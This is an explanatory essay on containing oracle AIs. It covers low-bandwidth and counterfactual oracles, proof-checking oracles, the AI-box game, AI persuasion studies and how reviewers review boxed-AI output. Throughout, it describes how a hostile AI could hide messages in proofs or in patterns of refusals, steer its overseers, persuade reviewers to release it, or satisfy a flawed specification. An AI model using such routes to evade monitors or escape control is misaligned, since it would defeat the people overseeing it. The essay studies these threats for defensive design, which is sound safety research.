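Research projects are harder to rank than share prices, and if the foundation funds only the project the oracle recommends, it has nothing to compare the results with. Armstrong's solution is to fund two projects from a list of a thousand, the one the oracle recommends and another chosen at random. The oracle earns a reward if its choice does better, and that judgement can be entirely subjective.

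This gives the oracle the same incentive as the stock-picking formula. Suppose the staff could somehow rank every project on the list. A project with rank $r(o)$ would beat $|L| - r(o)$ of the other $|L| - 1$ projects, so its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival is

$$\frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

which is $R(o)$. The second-best project on a list of five, for example, beats a random rival three times out of four. The staff can therefore reward the oracle for finding the best of a thousand projects by judging only two. The drawback is that any single result depends partly on luck, because an excellent recommendation can lose to an even better rival. The foundation also has to pay for a project that nobody recommended.

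The comparison is fair only if the judges don't know which project the oracle chose. Otherwise they may favour it, and the oracle could do well by choosing projects that are easy to praise. The teams shouldn't know either, since a recommendation from a superintelligence might attract better staff. Armstrong says the format works best when the top answer would remain the top answer after people heard it.

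A contest entry called "Overlooked Comment" used this kind of blind judging. The oracle picked the most undervalued comment on an online forum, and judges scored it alongside a few random comments without knowing which one the oracle had picked. Another entry asked an oracle to rank a million experiments by how much people would learn from them. A program would choose three at random for humans to carry out, and would keep the oracle's ranking secret until independent experts had ranked the results. The oracle would get a positive score only if its ranking of the three matched the experts' ranking.

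That second scheme would then reveal the oracle's ten favourite experiments in random order. There are about $3 \times 10^{53}$ ways to choose ten experiments from a million, so the list could carry roughly 177 bits, which is too much to call low bandwidth. If the program gave the reward before it revealed the list, a myopic oracle would have no reason to hide a message there, but a non-myopic oracle would still have enough room to do so.

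### Which questions fit the format?

Armstrong's 2019 contest offered $1,000 in prizes for questions to ask a low-bandwidth oracle or a counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer. He was the only judge, and there was no superintelligence to test the entries on. The contest is therefore better evidence of which questions people can fit into the format than of whether the answers would be safe.

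Many entrants submitted questions they might ask a wise adviser, such as "Can we trust you?" or "What is good?", without listing answers for the oracle to choose from. Other entries listed answers but gave no way to score the choice. One asked for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations, and offered several well-known theories as answers. Nobody would know by the end of any reasonable episode whether the oracle had picked the right one. While the contest was still open, Armstrong added a note telling entrants to specify the episode's length and how they would calculate the outcome. Armstrong remarked in a later reminder that some entrants had clearly misunderstood.

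Armstrong (2020), in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, split the low-bandwidth prize between William_S and Wei Dai. In William_S's entry, "Plan Criticism", people write a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible problems with it. The oracle picks one problem to investigate, and the staff pick another at random. They spend equal time on both and reward the oracle if its suggestion proves more useful. A bad answer wastes some of their time, and a hostile oracle could steer them away from a fatal flaw, but they can still investigate that flaw.

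Wei Dai's entry, "Pre-Crime 2", proposes asking an oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that someone is planning or committing. The oracle answers with a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search it, search more intrusively if they find enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to the seriousness of the crime.

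This fits the rules, but the list is hardly short. If the oracle can specify any ten-metre square of land and choose among twenty places to look, it has about 30 trillion possible answers, or roughly 45 bits. Nobody could check them one by one, so the staff would have to decide that a search anywhere is an acceptable risk, although people whose homes are searched might disagree. Wei Dai himself suggested that the scheme could support a "minimally intrusive police state".

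His "Bug Finder" entry also has a long list of possible answers, but a bad answer does much less harm. The oracle chooses a location in a computer program and a type of bug, and experts look for that bug there, so a wrong answer wastes an afternoon of their time. A program with a million lines and four types of bug gives four million possible answers, or about 22 bits.

The most general entry, "Consequentialist", asked the oracle to pick the best course of action from a list written by humans, with judges scoring the results later. Another participant pointed out that the oracle might advise against an option that would stop a hostile AI about to emerge elsewhere, because that AI could take over and give the oracle the maximum reward.

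One of the shortest questions in the contest was whether to release another AI that its developers were already convinced was safe. The oracle would only have to answer yes or no, but the developers could check a "yes" only by releasing the AI, and if they obeyed a "no", they might never learn whether it was right. Someone replied, "Don't let it control you with a single bit," and noted that the oracle could approve an AI that met the scoring criteria without being friendly.

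## What can be learned when a machine checks the answer and people see one bit?

The developers who asked whether to release their AI could check a "yes" only by acting on it. But a program can check a mathematical proof, regardless of who wrote it or why. An oracle could write a proof that no person ever reads, and people would see only the program's output, which is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. This design is usually called the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, after the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough to derive almost all ordinary mathematics.

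### From a talking machine to one bit

The design comes from an imagined argument between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that this would make it safe. Bob first argues that if the builders get the system's goals wrong, it may pursue something other than answering questions. He adds that a goal of "only answering questions" is hard to define exactly.

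Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for its answers. The AI can no longer build anything, but Bob points out that activity in its circuits affects the radio waves leaving the chamber. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware, so it can't work out which computations would change the signal. Bob replies that it can still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Even if Alice never mentions people, the AI may deduce a lot about them from its own code.

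Alice limits the answer to a few bits and releases it at a fixed time, so the system has little room to persuade anyone and can't send signals by varying its delay. Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice suggests using them to choose between two plans for dealing with dangerous AI, and Bob objects that a hostile system could pick the worse plan.

Her last restriction deals with dishonest answers. She chooses a theorem in advance and sends the AI's proof to a verifier, which prints 0 or 1. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the verifier so nobody can read the proof. Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless.

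### Why a 1 needs no trust in the oracle

A formal proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. The checker tests each step in order, which doesn't require understanding the argument or judging the oracle's motives.

A checker is *sound* if it accepts only valid proofs. If a theorem has no proof, nothing the oracle writes can make a sound checker print 1. The foundation's oracle, by contrast, could print B whether or not B was the better project.

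People still have to trust the checker and the axioms. The checker reads a long file written by a superintelligence, and a bug might let a false step through or even let the file take control of the checker. To reduce this risk, designers can keep the checker small and require two independently written checkers to agree before a 1 appears. The axioms have to be consistent, because contradictory axioms would prove every statement, but mathematicians have used these for about a century without finding a contradiction.

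A 0 is much harder to interpret. The theorem may be false, or true but impossible to prove from the axioms. A proof may exist that the oracle could not find in time, or the oracle may have found one and sent the checker gibberish. The staff can ask for a proof of the opposite statement, and a 1 for either would settle the matter. If both attempts give 0, the staff still can't tell whether the question is unanswerable, the question is hard, or the oracle refused to answer.

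Refusals can also influence what people do. Suppose the staff submit twenty theorems and the oracle could prove all of them. By choosing which proofs to hand over, it can send a 20-bit message. Every proof it provides is correct, but the pattern of proofs and refusals may decide what the staff work on next. Simon Fischer (2022), in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, calls this a potentially fatal obstacle to using such systems. He suggests replacing an AI that seems to be holding back, and deciding in advance which question will follow each possible result. The first remedy requires some idea of how hard each problem is, which people often lack for unsolved problems. The second works best if the questions are the same whatever the results, but then the staff can't build on what they learn.

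Another approach is to punish refusal. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2010) imagined a hostile genie in a bottle that would do almost anything to avoid destruction. Its owner sends it to a harmless otherworld if the filter reports a valid solution and destroys it if not, so it should hand over any solution it finds. In a later note, Christiano conceded that he could not prove an AI would respond to this incentive. It might refuse, for example, because it suspected it was in a simulation. In a second note, he wrote that the scheme did not work at all.

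### Colouring a network

Fischer extends the design from theorems to every problem in the class *NP*. These are yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a *certificate*, evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

Suppose five radio stations, A to E, stand in a ring, and neighbouring stations interfere if they use the same frequency. Are three frequencies enough? Mathematicians treat this as a graph-colouring problem, in which linked points must have different colours. The oracle sends the checker this certificate:

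| Station | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red | green | red | green | blue |

The checker compares the five neighbouring pairs, including E and A, finds that no pair shares a colour, and prints 1. With only two colours, the stations would have to alternate, which is impossible around a ring of five. All 32 certificates would fail, so the oracle could not get a 1. Anyone can solve the five-station problem on paper, but finding a valid colouring for 5,000 stations could be extremely hard. Checking one would still take only one comparison per link.

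The certificate stays hidden even after it has passed, because the oracle could use it to send people a message. The ring has 30 valid three-colour certificates, so an oracle that chose which one people saw could send them almost five bits. A long proof would let it send far more. Christiano warned that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, could also contain an encoded threat. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010), he suggested displaying an answer only if the problem has just one correct solution and a program can verify it.

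Suppose the staff specify a molecular machine and ask whether a design for it exists. Readers of Fischer's post pointed out that a 1 would confirm that it does without giving the staff the design, which could be extremely hard to find.

Fischer replied that they can extract it with more questions. For the ring, they ask whether there is a valid colouring in which A is red. If there is, they ask whether there is one in which A and B are both red and, if not, one in which A is red and B is green. They continue this way through the other stations. They never need more than two questions per station, because if two colours fail the third must work. If they always try red, then green, then blue, an honest oracle will lead them to the first valid colouring in that order, which is the one in the table. The order of the questions determines the result, so the oracle has no choice to make.

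The same method would need about two questions per bit to recover a proof, which is far too slow for a long one. Christiano described a faster version that needs about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. In this version, the staff add random conditions until exactly one proof satisfies them all, and only then let the filter pass that proof.

This works only if the oracle doesn't withhold certificates. If it wanted the staff to end up with a different colouring, it could send gibberish whenever that colouring did not fit the question. The staff would take each 0 as a "no" and try the next colour, so the oracle could lead them to any of the 30 valid colourings.

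### Proving that the answer is no

To prevent this, the oracle must be able to prove a "no" as well as a "yes". Fischer proposes using *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can make random choices that the prover can't see. An honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim, while any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

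For example, one network joins six points in a ring, and another joins six points in two separate triangles. The oracle claims that these are different networks, not one network with its points relabelled. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one, shuffles its labels and sends it to the oracle, which has to say which of the two it is.

If the networks are different, the oracle can do this every time. If they were the same, the shuffled copy would give no clue to the coin toss, and the oracle could only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly in all twenty rounds would be $(1/2)^{20}$, about one in a million. The verifier never has to search through all possible relabellings.

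Interactive proofs cover far more problems than NP does. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, they cover exactly the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in many generalised games and the claim that a network has *no* valid colouring of a given kind. Fischer uses the term "IP-oracle" for a box that runs such a protocol and releases only the verdict. If the box fails to prove either "yes" or "no", the staff know that they have no answer and don't mistake silence for a "no".

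Fischer did not know how much extra work the protocol would require of the oracle. The proof of the theorem shows that the prover can compute its replies with polynomial memory, but computing them could still take an impractical amount of time. If the oracle can't or won't complete the proof, the staff know no more than they did before.

### Is the safe version useless?

Bob, speaking for researchers at MIRI, objects that people rarely know exactly which theorem they need. He estimates that if Alice's machine had always been available, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's work would be only a week or a month ahead, because most of it is thinking up the theorems. If Alice let the AI suggest theorems about how to build safe AI, it could again send people much more than one bit, and it might hide a trap in the design.

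Fischer's list of uses partly supports Bob. Fischer thinks an IP-oracle could clearly find proofs, design software and hardware to a specification, and break codes. But he doubts any of this would amount to a *pivotal act*, which in this case means preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He thinks designing molecular machines would be enough, but he is unsure whether anyone could write the mathematical specification.

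One bit can still be useful to anyone with a less ambitious goal. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a 1 confirming the hypothesis would remove that assumption from all of them. Many other questions could be asked too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a catalogue of 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of them still unsolved.

The most practical use may be checking existing designs. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) notes that engineers mainly use theorem-proving software to verify hardware and critical programs. The foundation's staff could write the program that displays the oracle's letter and ask for a proof that the program never displays anything except A or B. They would already have the program, so they would need only the 1.

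### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Sarma and Hay wanted to connect theorem provers with mathematical software as a step towards safer oracles. They observed that writing a formal proof was often harder than doing the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. AI systems now do much of the work of writing formal proofs, often in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

A public leaderboard run by Lean comes close to Alice's procedure. People first review the theorem statements, then outside participants submit proofs and a program checks them. The top system, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems by early September 2026. However, the organisers prefer problems with known solutions. The leaderboard also links to public proofs where available, so readers see much more than one bit.

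OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 research problems and, on October 6, 2026, published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

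Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Anyone can rerun the check on these proofs, so a reader who accepts the formal statement and trusts Lean doesn't have to trust OpenAI or its model. The rest depend on human review, which has barely begun. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

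Even a successful check applies only to the formal proof and not to an essay published beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a simple inequality:

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

A chatbot was asked to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof factorised the left-hand side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The chatbot silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid Lean proof, so the check succeeded even though the original argument was wrong.

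They found similar mismatches in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. In one place, the bound stated in the paper is stronger than the one proved in Lean. The main theorem may still be correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

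A provability oracle would avoid this confusion because nobody would see an essay. But if people read the oracle's explanation because its proof had passed, they would be trusting text that no machine had checked.

OpenAI's release weakens one half of Bob's argument because, if the results hold up, an AI can now answer hundreds of precisely stated research questions, and there would be plenty of work for a machine that only proved theorems. It strengthens the other half because verdicts alone are not what mathematicians want most. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Just one of the thirty had a Lean proof. Others complain that the papers are too hard to follow, and a bare 1 would teach them even less about why a theorem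 is true.

Some mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because the questions seemed too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI may be learning to choose problems, which Bob considered the hardest part. But Alice's design depends on people choosing the theorem, so letting the AI choose it would remove the restriction that made the 1 safe.

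### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the foundation wants a program that puts its list of donors in alphabetical order. The staff specify that, for every input, the names in the output must be in alphabetical order. The oracle designs a program that deletes every name and returns an empty list. An empty list has no names out of order, so the program meets the specification and the checker correctly prints 1. When the foundation runs the program, it loses its list of donors.

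The staff can add that the output must contain the same names as the input. They might still forget to require that the program finish within a minute, or that it not send the list to anyone else. A hostile oracle that could choose any program that met the specification would look for requirements they had forgotten.

Taking that choice away doesn't solve the problem. If the staff extract the shortest program that meets the original specification, they may well get the one that returns an empty list. Christiano made the same point about cures for cancer. If almost every cure that fits the description would also wipe out humanity, one that no genie picked could still be deadly. A proof about a physical design also depends on the equations it uses. A proof that a battery will deliver enough power does not rule out a fire if the equations leave out heat.

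Reading the specification is much less work than reading the proof. For ten earlier results that OpenAI published in August 2026, noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But somebody has to understand those statements. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), which discusses AI-generated attacks on encryption, warns that the value of a Lean proof depends heavily on how people formulate the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts.

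The task is hardest when people want the oracle to design another AI. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano imagined a box that would release a new AI only if a program could certify it as friendly to humans. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the scheme said its weak point was the friendliness test, not the box. Another participant thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a friendly AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build one themselves. People would have to define "friendly" formally, and any harmful AI that met the definition would pass the test.

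## What does a recording add, and who should read it?

A program can check a proof, but there is no comparable check on whether a battery project deserves the money. If the oracle prints B, the foundation's staff will want to know why, and the recording is the obvious place to look. They could read it after something goes wrong, to find out what happened, or before the operator sees the letter, to decide whether to use the answer.

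| | Accident record | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Inputs, outputs, times and rewards | The answer and the oracle's reasons for it |
| Who holds it | Someone independent of the operator | The reviewers |
| When they open it | After something goes wrong | Before the operator sees the answer |
| What it can prevent | The same failure happening again | The use of a bad answer |

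### A flight recorder for the box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store the machine's sensor readings and data on its internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why the machine caused an accident.

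*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a draft standard for robots that interact directly with people. The recorder stores time-stamped entries, which can include sensor readings, motor commands, any text the robot receives or produces, and its decisions with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves.

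This one-way rule matters even more for an oracle. If the system could read its own log, it would have a memory that survived every reset and could use it to continue a plan from one episode to the next. According to the draft standard, a log could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but a robot that read its own recorder would break the rule.

The foundation's log should contain the question, the background information, the list of allowed answers, the reward and everything the system tried to print, including output that the release device discarded. The operator shouldn't hold the log, because investigators may need to find the operator's mistakes.

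*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They rely on interviews and documents as well as recorded data, and in aviation they work separately from anyone assigning blame, so that witnesses will speak openly. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers rehearsed such an investigation. Some acted out an accident, and others interviewed them and compared their accounts with the robot's log. An inquiry at the foundation would need interviews too, because a log can't show why the operator trusted the letter.

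Some details of the draft standard suit robots better than oracles. When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest entries. That works when a robot has just knocked someone over, because the relevant entries are recent. But the software from Project B might fail three years after the oracle recommended it, when the relevant entries may be gone. The standard also protects each entry with a simple checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, because anyone able to rewrite an entry could recalculate its checksum. The foundation would do better to keep every entry on storage that allows additions but no changes.

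Even a perfect log may not explain much. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a robot that follows explicit rules, but a superintelligence's internal record might be billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The inputs and outputs might show only that the oracle printed B, and an honest oracle could also have printed B by mistake.

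An accident record also doesn't deter a myopic oracle, because punishment after the episode doesn't change the reward it cares about. The record helps only once people read it and learn from it, and developers did not recognise some of the 2026 incidents in AI testing until weeks or months after they happened.

### One bit for the operator and 80,000 for the reviewers

Reading the log earlier would let the foundation stop a bad grant before it spends any money. Suppose the oracle writes a 10,000-character explanation of its choice, and three reviewers read it before the operator sees the letter. The operator still receives one bit, but the reviewers receive 80,000 bits, at eight bits per character.

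Readable English is more predictable than random characters, so a better estimate might be one bit per character, or 10,000 bits in all. This makes no practical difference because, with a baseline risk of one in a million, the limit from the length of the answer list was already useless at 20 bits. Threats, bribes and long arguments, which the two-letter list kept away from the operator, can now reach the reviewers.

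Reviewers can do more than approve or block an answer, even if that is their only official role. They have colleagues, telephones and perhaps keys to the building. A reviewer persuaded by the transcript could recommend a longer answer list next year, or argue for connecting the box to a network.

*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* applies the same reasoning to researchers who test advanced AI. Every additional person who looks at a superintelligence's output is another point of failure, even if that person is well informed and means well. The essay concludes that, for a sufficiently capable system, removing a researcher or an inspection tool may be safer than adding one.

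The essay's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot. He came to believe that it was "a sweet kid", shared confidential information about it and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google later dismissed him. The essay regards this as an accident, since LaMDA was probably not pursuing any plan. This is only one case, but Lemoine's job was to examine the system.

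### The AI-box experiment

The best-known attempt to test whether words alone could free a boxed AI is a role-playing game. One person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They exchange typed messages, usually for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, ran the first two games in 2002. He played the AI and promised the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they kept him in the box. Both let him out. He had agreed with them beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and wrote the fuller rules afterwards.

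Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so being tricked into it doesn't count. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none. They have to keep talking until the time is up, though, and can't consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that a week has passed. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree.

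In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three later games for higher stakes, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and then stopped, for a total of three wins in five games. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Justin Corwin ran 26 games with no time limit, and both men won often but not always. The site doesn't give a count of Corwin's wins.

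We can't estimate a success rate for boxed AIs from these results. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers weren't a random sample, because they had approached him, while Corwin approached his own players. Even with a random sample, Yudkowsky's three wins in five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky hasn't published his transcripts, so nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on a trained reviewer. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

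Other players have had mixed results. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting, but in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, the gatekeeper let the AI out.

The games' rules also prevent the most obvious precautions. One commenter on the frustrated player's account said that, faced with a real AI, they would think overnight and ask other smart people. A reviewing committee could do both. It would also read a finished text, so the oracle couldn't adjust its argument to each reader's reactions. However, a human played the AI in all of these games. The wins show that a few hours of text can get some people to do what they had resolved not to do, which is reason enough not to rely on a reviewer's resolve.

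### How persuasive are current AI systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A program then matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again.

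The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers later gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
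|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to the control conversation. The coached debaters' figure for AI's lead uses only the AI conversations in their own experiment.

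In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

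Those claims had about the same association with persuasion whether they were accurate or inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a reason to doubt that reviewers will simply notice when something is wrong.

A 10,000-character transcript is about as long as the AI's side of one of these conversations, since six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words. But the foundation's reviewers, unlike the participants, would know that an AI had written the text, would be looking for deception and could check its claims. Experts might also resist persuasion better, since AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. The study tested how well champion debaters persuade other people, though, not how well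 they resist persuasion.

The effects also faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. This suggests that waiting before making a decision is worthwhile, but the study doesn't show how much of the effect would disappear overnight or in a week.

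### Can a weaker player spot a hostile chess adviser?

The participants in those experiments had no particular reason to suspect their partners. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed a test in which the person receiving advice has reason to be suspicious. A chess player gets an adviser who is much stronger than either player. The adviser is either friendly and wants her to win, or hostile and wants her to lose. She knows the probability that the adviser is hostile, but not whether it is. That probability is high enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it, so she can benefit only by judging when to listen.

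The proposal starts with four AI programs: the player, the two advisers and an opponent. They would learn by playing huge numbers of games, as the program AlphaZero did. The opponent would train separately, without information about the advisers. On each turn, the player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so researchers could see exactly when the advice changed the player's choice. Humans would later take over as players.

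Some simple numbers show what she would need to be good at. Suppose she wins 50 per cent of her games alone, 90 per cent if she follows a friendly adviser and 10 per cent if she follows a hostile one. If $p$ is the chance that her adviser is friendly, following every suggestion wins her a fraction of games equal to

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

This beats playing alone only if $p$ is above one half. If she recognised the hostile adviser at the start of half the games in which she had one, and then ignored it, she would win 30 per cent of her games with hostile advisers. Listening would then beat playing alone if $p$ were above one third. But if she also dismissed half of the friendly advisers, the threshold would return to one half. Suspicion helps her only if she dismisses hostile advisers more often than friendly ones.

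That may be difficult. The best move in a chess position can look strange to a human, so a friendly adviser may have to choose moves that are good and also look good. A hostile adviser would avoid obvious blunders and look for moves that seem strong but lose several turns later. It could also begin with good advice to win her trust, but she might then reach a position strong enough to win without further help.

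A player who is unlikely to succeed alone can have good reason to follow advice from an adviser who is probably hostile. Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize behind one of $N$ doors, where the adviser knows which door it is and the player does not. A blind guess succeeds with probability $1/N$, so the advice is worth following whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly is higher than that. With 100 doors, she should listen even if the adviser is 98 per cent likely to be hostile. A player in a nearly lost chess position is in a similar situation. The proposal tries to exclude such cases because following the advice is rational but doesn't show whether the player can tell good advice from bad.

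A weaker judge has the best chance when someone can demonstrate the mistake. A chess opponent can do this within a few moves, and a proof checker can do it by finding an invalid step. With a mistaken grant, it may take years to find out that it was a mistake. One variation on the chess test would let a friendly and a hostile adviser debate in front of the player, so that the friendly one could point out the trap. But the player would need to understand the explanation, and the hostile adviser could accuse the friendly one of setting a trap too.

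### Automated reviewers, summaries, extra readers and delays

The foundation could avoid exposing people to the transcript by giving it to a program that can only pass or block the answer. If the release device shows the default letter when the program blocks an answer, the operator still receives only one bit. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* likewise prefers not to have people read all the outputs, and instead suggests an automated test that returns a percentage. A whole-number percentage carries less than seven bits.

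A simple review program finds only what its designers programmed it to detect. It could flag a threat or a request for network access but would probably miss a bad project supported by a persuasive argument. A more capable AI reviewer might understand the argument, but then the foundation would have to trust that the oracle couldn't deceive the reviewer and that the two systems wouldn't cooperate. If the reviewer blocked material silently, the staff wouldn't know that it had found anything.

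Summaries give people more information. A 200-character summary is 50 times shorter than the transcript, but at eight bits per character it still carries 1,600 bits, and it may repeat the oracle's most persuasive sentence. A form with five yes-or-no questions carries only five bits. The questions might cover whether the explanation names any of the staff or relies on a claim that nobody can check. The form will omit any warning sign its designers didn't anticipate, and someone or something still has to read the transcript to fill it in.

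Extra readers can make the process safer or more dangerous, depending on what each of them can do alone. Suppose each reader has an independent 5 per cent chance of being won over by a transcript. With five readers, the chance that at least one is won over is 23 per cent, but the chance that all five are is only about one in three million. The foundation gets the lower risk only if it requires all five to agree on every important decision. If any reader can open the box alone, the risk is 23 per cent.

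The readers' judgments are also unlikely to be independent if they all see the same text. An argument that convinces one engineer may well convince four others with the same training. It would help to choose readers with different backgrounds, keep them apart and not tell the oracle who they are. If approval must be unanimous, an oracle trying to stop a good project would have to alarm only one reader.

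The foundation could instead ask several experts to investigate Project B without showing them the oracle's reasons. They would check the answer against the outside world, and the oracle would have no text with which to persuade them. This would take longer, and the experts might miss a flaw that only the oracle could foresee, but it would still be easier than investigating every project on a list of a thousand.

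Reviewers can delay either their decision or their reading of the transcript. If they read it now and decide a week later, they have time to check its claims and talk to other people, but the oracle has already had a chance to influence them. If they leave it sealed until the reward is final and the staff have stopped the system, a myopic oracle has no reason to tailor its answer to them.

A sealed transcript can't help the foundation decide whether to fund Project B, so it becomes another accident record. The operator still reads the letter during the episode, and the oracle can still gain from the operator's response. To remove that motive as well, the designers would have to base the reward on answers that nobody reads.

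## What if the AI is rewarded only for answers nobody reads?

If nobody ever read an oracle's answers, it could gain nothing by putting a threat or a trick in them, but it would also be useless. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *counterfactual oracle* avoids this problem by hiding a few answers at random and rewarding the system only for those. The system has to answer before anyone knows whether people will read the answer, so it should answer as if nobody will.

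### One forecast with two possible endings

Suppose the foundation wants a forecast of a battery company's profit next year, in millions of dollars. The staff define profit precisely and write down which published accounts the figure will come from. They start the system, which sends its forecast to a sealed store. A device outside the box then draws a random number from 1 to 100.

If the number is anything but 1, the staff immediately stop the system with a reward of zero, before the operator reads the forecast. If the number is 1, an *erasure event* occurs, and no person ever sees the forecast. A machine keeps a copy, waits a year for the accounts, compares the forecast with the actual figure and rewards the system for accuracy.

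| | Usual case | Erasure event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99 per cent | 1 per cent |
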